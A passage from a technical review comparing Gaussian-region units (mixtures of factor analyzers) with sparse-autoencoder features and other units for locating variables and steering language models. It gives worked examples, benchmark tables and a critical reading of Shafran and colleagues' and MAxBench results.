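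Newer methods build the groups into the dictionary. Block-sparse featurizers replace single directions with sets of directions that can represent a curve or surface as a unit. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) notes that a group with room for such a shape may still not learn it, and uses annotated objects during training to tie particular groups to particular concepts. This again requires labels, which SAEs were meant to make unnecessary.

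## Gaussian regions: a region-based unit tested against sparse features

Shafran and colleagues divide activation space into regions by clustering, describe the variation inside each region, and compare the result with SAE features on localisation and steering benchmarks. An SAE, by contrast, spreads a curve or a broad theme over many directions. This is the most direct comparison of regions and directions as units for editing a language model.

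### A centre and a few local axes

Their method, a mixture of factor analyzers, is a statistical model from the 1990s. It treats each activation as if it came from one of K regions, according to the formula

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε.

Here μₖ is the centre of region k, and the columns of the matrix Wₖ are its local axes. The vector z gives the position along those axes and follows a standard normal distribution, and ε is independent noise in each coordinate. For example, if a region has its centre at (4, 2) and a single axis (1, 1), the activation (5, 3.1) is the centre, plus one step along the axis, plus noise of (0, 0.1).

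The activations in region k therefore form a Gaussian cloud with mean μₖ and covariance

Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ,

where Ψ holds the noise variances, which all regions share. If πₖ is the share of activations that come from region k, the density of the whole cloud is

p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x | μₖ, Cₖ).

Training adjusts the centres, axes, noise and shares to make the observed activations as probable as possible. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a new activation belongs to each region.

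Shafran and colleagues trained 12 of these mixtures on activations from two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions per mixture. They trained each mixture on 100 million activations from general text and gave every region ten axes. Rotating a region's axes among themselves leaves its covariance unchanged, so a single axis has no fixed meaning. The unit is therefore the region's centre together with the subspace its axes span.

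One region often covers only part of a concept. For 670 regions, the researchers asked a language model whether the three nearest regions shared the same theme. At least one did in 61% of cases, and all three did in 20%, so the distance between centres is a usable guide to related regions. Related SAE features are harder to find by comparing their vectors. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reports that the angle between vectors did not group the features for colours, days or temperature.

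The region description is also much shorter, with only a centre and a local offset, whereas an SAE adds up many features. Shafran and colleagues found that parts that made sense in context accounted for 96% of the decomposition, by length, for regions and 29% for SAEs. But the two figures come from different tests. For the local offset, people judged whether the nearest activations in the region shared a concept. For an SAE feature, a language model judged whether a stored description fitted the passage, so a poor description would count against a good feature.

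### Moving towards a centre

The method offers two edits:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμ and x′ = x + Wv.

The left-hand edit moves the activation part of the way to a region's centre, with α between 0 and 1. The right-hand edit adds a local offset, where v sets the distance along each axis.

In a region with centre (4, 2) and axis (1, 1), setting α to ½ moves each activation halfway to the centre. An activation at (0, 4) moves to (2, 3), a shift of (2, −1), and one at (6, −2) moves to (5, 0), a shift of (−1, 2). The shifts point in nearly opposite directions because both activations move toward the centre, and an activation already there would not move at all. The local offset with v = 1 instead adds (1, 1) to any activation, so it is ordinary steering along a direction.

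In Llama, moving towards the centre of a region for film genres raised the probability of words such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom". One of the region's axes promoted fantasy and role-playing games, and another promoted detectives and spies. A narrower region for the word "National" had one axis for sports leagues and another for committees and Congress. These are selected examples, but they show how the two edits could work together, with the centre setting the topic and the offset refining it.

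Moving towards a centre is closer to adding a vector than the example suggests. The edit can also be written as

x′ = (1 − α)(x + (α/(1 − α))μ),

which adds a multiple of μ and then shrinks the result. With α = ½, adding the whole of μ to the two starting points gives (4, 6) and (10, 0), exactly twice the edited activations (2, 3) and (5, 0). Because Llama and Gemma rescale activations before each layer reads them, the next layer receives practically the same input either way. The edits differ after that, because a longer activation outweighs what later layers add to it.

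On 100 regions in Gemma, moving towards the centre gave an average steering score of 0.24, compared with 0.124 for adding the centre as a vector. For SAE features, addition scored slightly higher (0.195) than moving part of the way to the feature vector (0.177). Shafran and colleagues conclude that centres mainly encode absolute positions, but the strengths they tried for the two edits may not have been equivalent, which could also explain some of the gap.

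### Locating variables

The localisation test used the city and multiple-choice questions from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The variables are a city's continent, language or country for the city questions, and the position of the right answer for the multiple-choice questions. An optimiser chose which units to copy between runs. For the mixtures, the units were the region's identity and the coordinates inside it. The learned directions come from distributed alignment search. The table shows each method's percent accuracy at its best layer.

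| Model and variable | Regions | SAE features | Principal components | Neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 85.7 | 71.7 | 70.0 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 64.0 | 58.9 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 60.0 | 56.1 | 53.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, answer position | 80.2 | 64.9 | 77.9 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 81.6 | 70.6 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
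| Llama, language | 67.3 | 56.8 | 57.0 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 62.8 | 57.6 | 54.0 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, answer position | 70.5 | 65.6 | 74.3 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

Regions beat SAE features in all eight rows, by 4 to 15 points. They beat neurons in five rows, and beat learned directions only on continents, by small margins. On answer position, learned directions beat regions by 12 points in Gemma and 21 in Llama.

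In at least one case, comparing only the best layers overstates the regions' advantage. On answer position in Gemma, SAE features scored higher in 15 of the 26 layers, and the averages over all layers were almost identical, at 51.0 for SAE features and 50.9 for regions. The regions' lead came from the last nine layers, where both methods scored higher than in earlier layers.

Some of the mixtures' advantage may come from their training data. The SAEs were trained on general text, while Shafran and colleagues fitted new, much smaller mixtures of 25 to 250 regions to the benchmark's own training examples.

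In a further control on the city questions, a single factor analyzer, which has one centre and one set of axes for the whole space, matched the full mixture. This suggests that the mixture's success there didn't depend on dividing the space into regions. The mixture's centres were also enough without any axes, scoring 86, 64 and 59 in Gemma. Either a set of centres or one global subspace could therefore carry the information.

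For answer position in Gemma, both parts of the mixture were needed. Accuracy fell from 80% to 39% with centres alone, and the single analyzer reached 35%. This is better evidence for local structure, but principal components, which are global directions, scored 77.9%, so the single analyzer may have failed because it had too few axes.

### Steering towards a theme

For the steering test, Shafran and colleagues randomly selected 250 regions and 250 SAE features per layer. They applied each edit while the model continued the words "I think that", generating eight continuations at each of 15 strengths. GPT-4o-mini scored the continuations as in AxBench, but only for concept and fluency, and the final score came from the best strength. Since some SAE features suppress their concept, they also tested each feature with its sign reversed and kept the better result.

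The median score for regions was roughly twice that for SAE features in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, though regions did not improve on SAE features in Llama's early layer. Regions also beat mean-difference vectors in most settings. Using 32,000 regions instead of 1,000 did not consistently improve scores. Prompting and ReFT-r1, the trained steering vector from AxBench, beat every unsupervised method, including regions.

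The gain came entirely from the concept rating. At all four layers and all three mixture sizes, the regions were less fluent on average than SAE features. In Gemma's later layer, their average fluency was between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 1.00 for SAE features. The size of the gain also depends on the statistic. In the preliminary sample of 100, the averages were 0.24 for regions and 0.195 for SAE features, which is much less than a doubling.

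Each method steered towards its own concepts, so the comparison is less exact than it looks. A language model described each region from the passages most typical of it, while the SAE features came with published descriptions. A region for films may be an easier target than a feature for a particular turn of phrase. The SAE features were also a random sample, and Jørgensen and Hansen, like Arad and colleagues, found that selecting features carefully makes SAE steering much stronger.

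Moving activations a fraction α of the way to a centre shrinks all the differences between them by the same fraction, including differences that reflect what the user asked. In the two-number example, the starting points were (6, −6) apart and ended (3, −3) apart. The prompt "I think that" is short and gave the model no task, so it contained little information that steering could remove. A fairer test of control would also check whether the steered model still answers a question.

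### A second benchmark with mixed results

Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *MAxBench*, and it is the closest thing to an independent replication. They used six concepts with many members: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. They trained new mixtures of 9,000 regions and, for each concept, picked the one region whose probability rose most on examples of the concept. While the model answered ordinary instructions, they moved its activations part of the way toward random points drawn from that region.

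A language model rated the answers on their use of the concept, their fluency and how well they followed the instruction. A fourth score measured diversity, so a method could not do well by mentioning only dogs. The table gives the harmonic mean of the four scores, which has a maximum of 2.

| Method | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian region | 1.40 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.30 |
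| SAE features | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Mean-difference vector | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| Average of concept examples, with principal axes | 1.58 | 1.44 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| The same average, with random spread | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.61 |

Regions outperformed SAE features in two models. SAE features did better in the other two, including Llama 3.1 8B, the only model family and size that both studies tested. They did better there even though this benchmark moved activations only part of the way to a target for every method. In the earlier study, SAE features had done slightly worse with that kind of edit.

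The regions also performed inconsistently across concepts. On days of the week in Llama, the chosen region scored 0.32, against 1.40 for SAE features and 1.71 for a curve fitted using Wurgaft and colleagues' method. In Gemma 3 27B, the region for days scored 1.51 and beat the SAE features. One likely reason is that only one region was used for each concept. If a concept extends over several neighbouring regions, the best one may cover only part of it or mix it with something else. Appapogu and colleagues did not test groups of neighbouring regions.

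Their fourth row supports the idea of a centre more than the first does. The method in that row builds what is in effect a single region from labelled examples of the concept. It takes their average activation as the centre, adds a few axes of variation, and draws points from the result. It beat SAE features in all four models and the unsupervised region in three. When the researchers kept the axes but centred them on the origin, the scores fell in every model.

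The importance of the axes varied by model. In the smallest model, spreading points around the average in random directions did almost as well as the Gaussian region. In the other three models, this failed badly, so knowing the average was not enough.

### What kind of region this is

These results show that a region can be a practical unit for steering once it has a centre, at least in some models. Black and colleagues already had clusters in 2022, and Shafran and colleagues added a description of the variation inside each cluster, a mixture large enough to cover general text, and a measured effect on what the model writes.

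The Gaussian regions differ from the polytopes that motivated the earlier work because the mixture is fitted only to where activations lie, not to what the network computes from them. One Gaussian may span a huge number of polytopes. It may also fit badly where activations are rare, because the method assigns an unusual activation to some region even if none describes it well. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) instead computes centres for the network's actual affine regions, which keeps the connection to what the network computes. Those centres depend on which layers the researcher includes, so the same activation can have several.

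Inside a region, the method still uses directions, since the local offset is a sum of vectors. Answer position in Gemma depended on that offset. Regions therefore limit where a set of directions applies but do not replace directions. Other methods from 2026 combine the two differently. CHaRS, described in *One Vector or Many?* (2026), clusters examples with and without a concept, matches the clusters, and moves each activation along a blend of the resulting vectors, giving more weight to nearby clusters. *One Vector or Many?* tests maps of this kind on toxic text but does not check whether toxic activations form separate regions.

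A region can also provide a stopping condition for steering. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) pushes activations towards the centre of a chosen cluster and applies no push once the model is in that cluster, whereas a fixed steering vector has no built-in test for when to stop.

Combining concepts remains as difficult as it was for the clusters of 2022. A mixture's region probabilities add up to 1, so ½ for "duck" and ½ for "sunny day" means that the activation could belong to either region, not that it contains both concepts. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) likewise notes that its own method, which builds regions around individual activations, does not split an activation near A and B into A plus B. Moving an activation halfway to the "sunny day" centre would also remove half of whatever made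 it about a duck. Block-sparse featurizers avoid this problem by writing an activation as a sum of positions in several small subspaces, as *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) explains, so a researcher could in principle change the weather without changing the representation of the duck.
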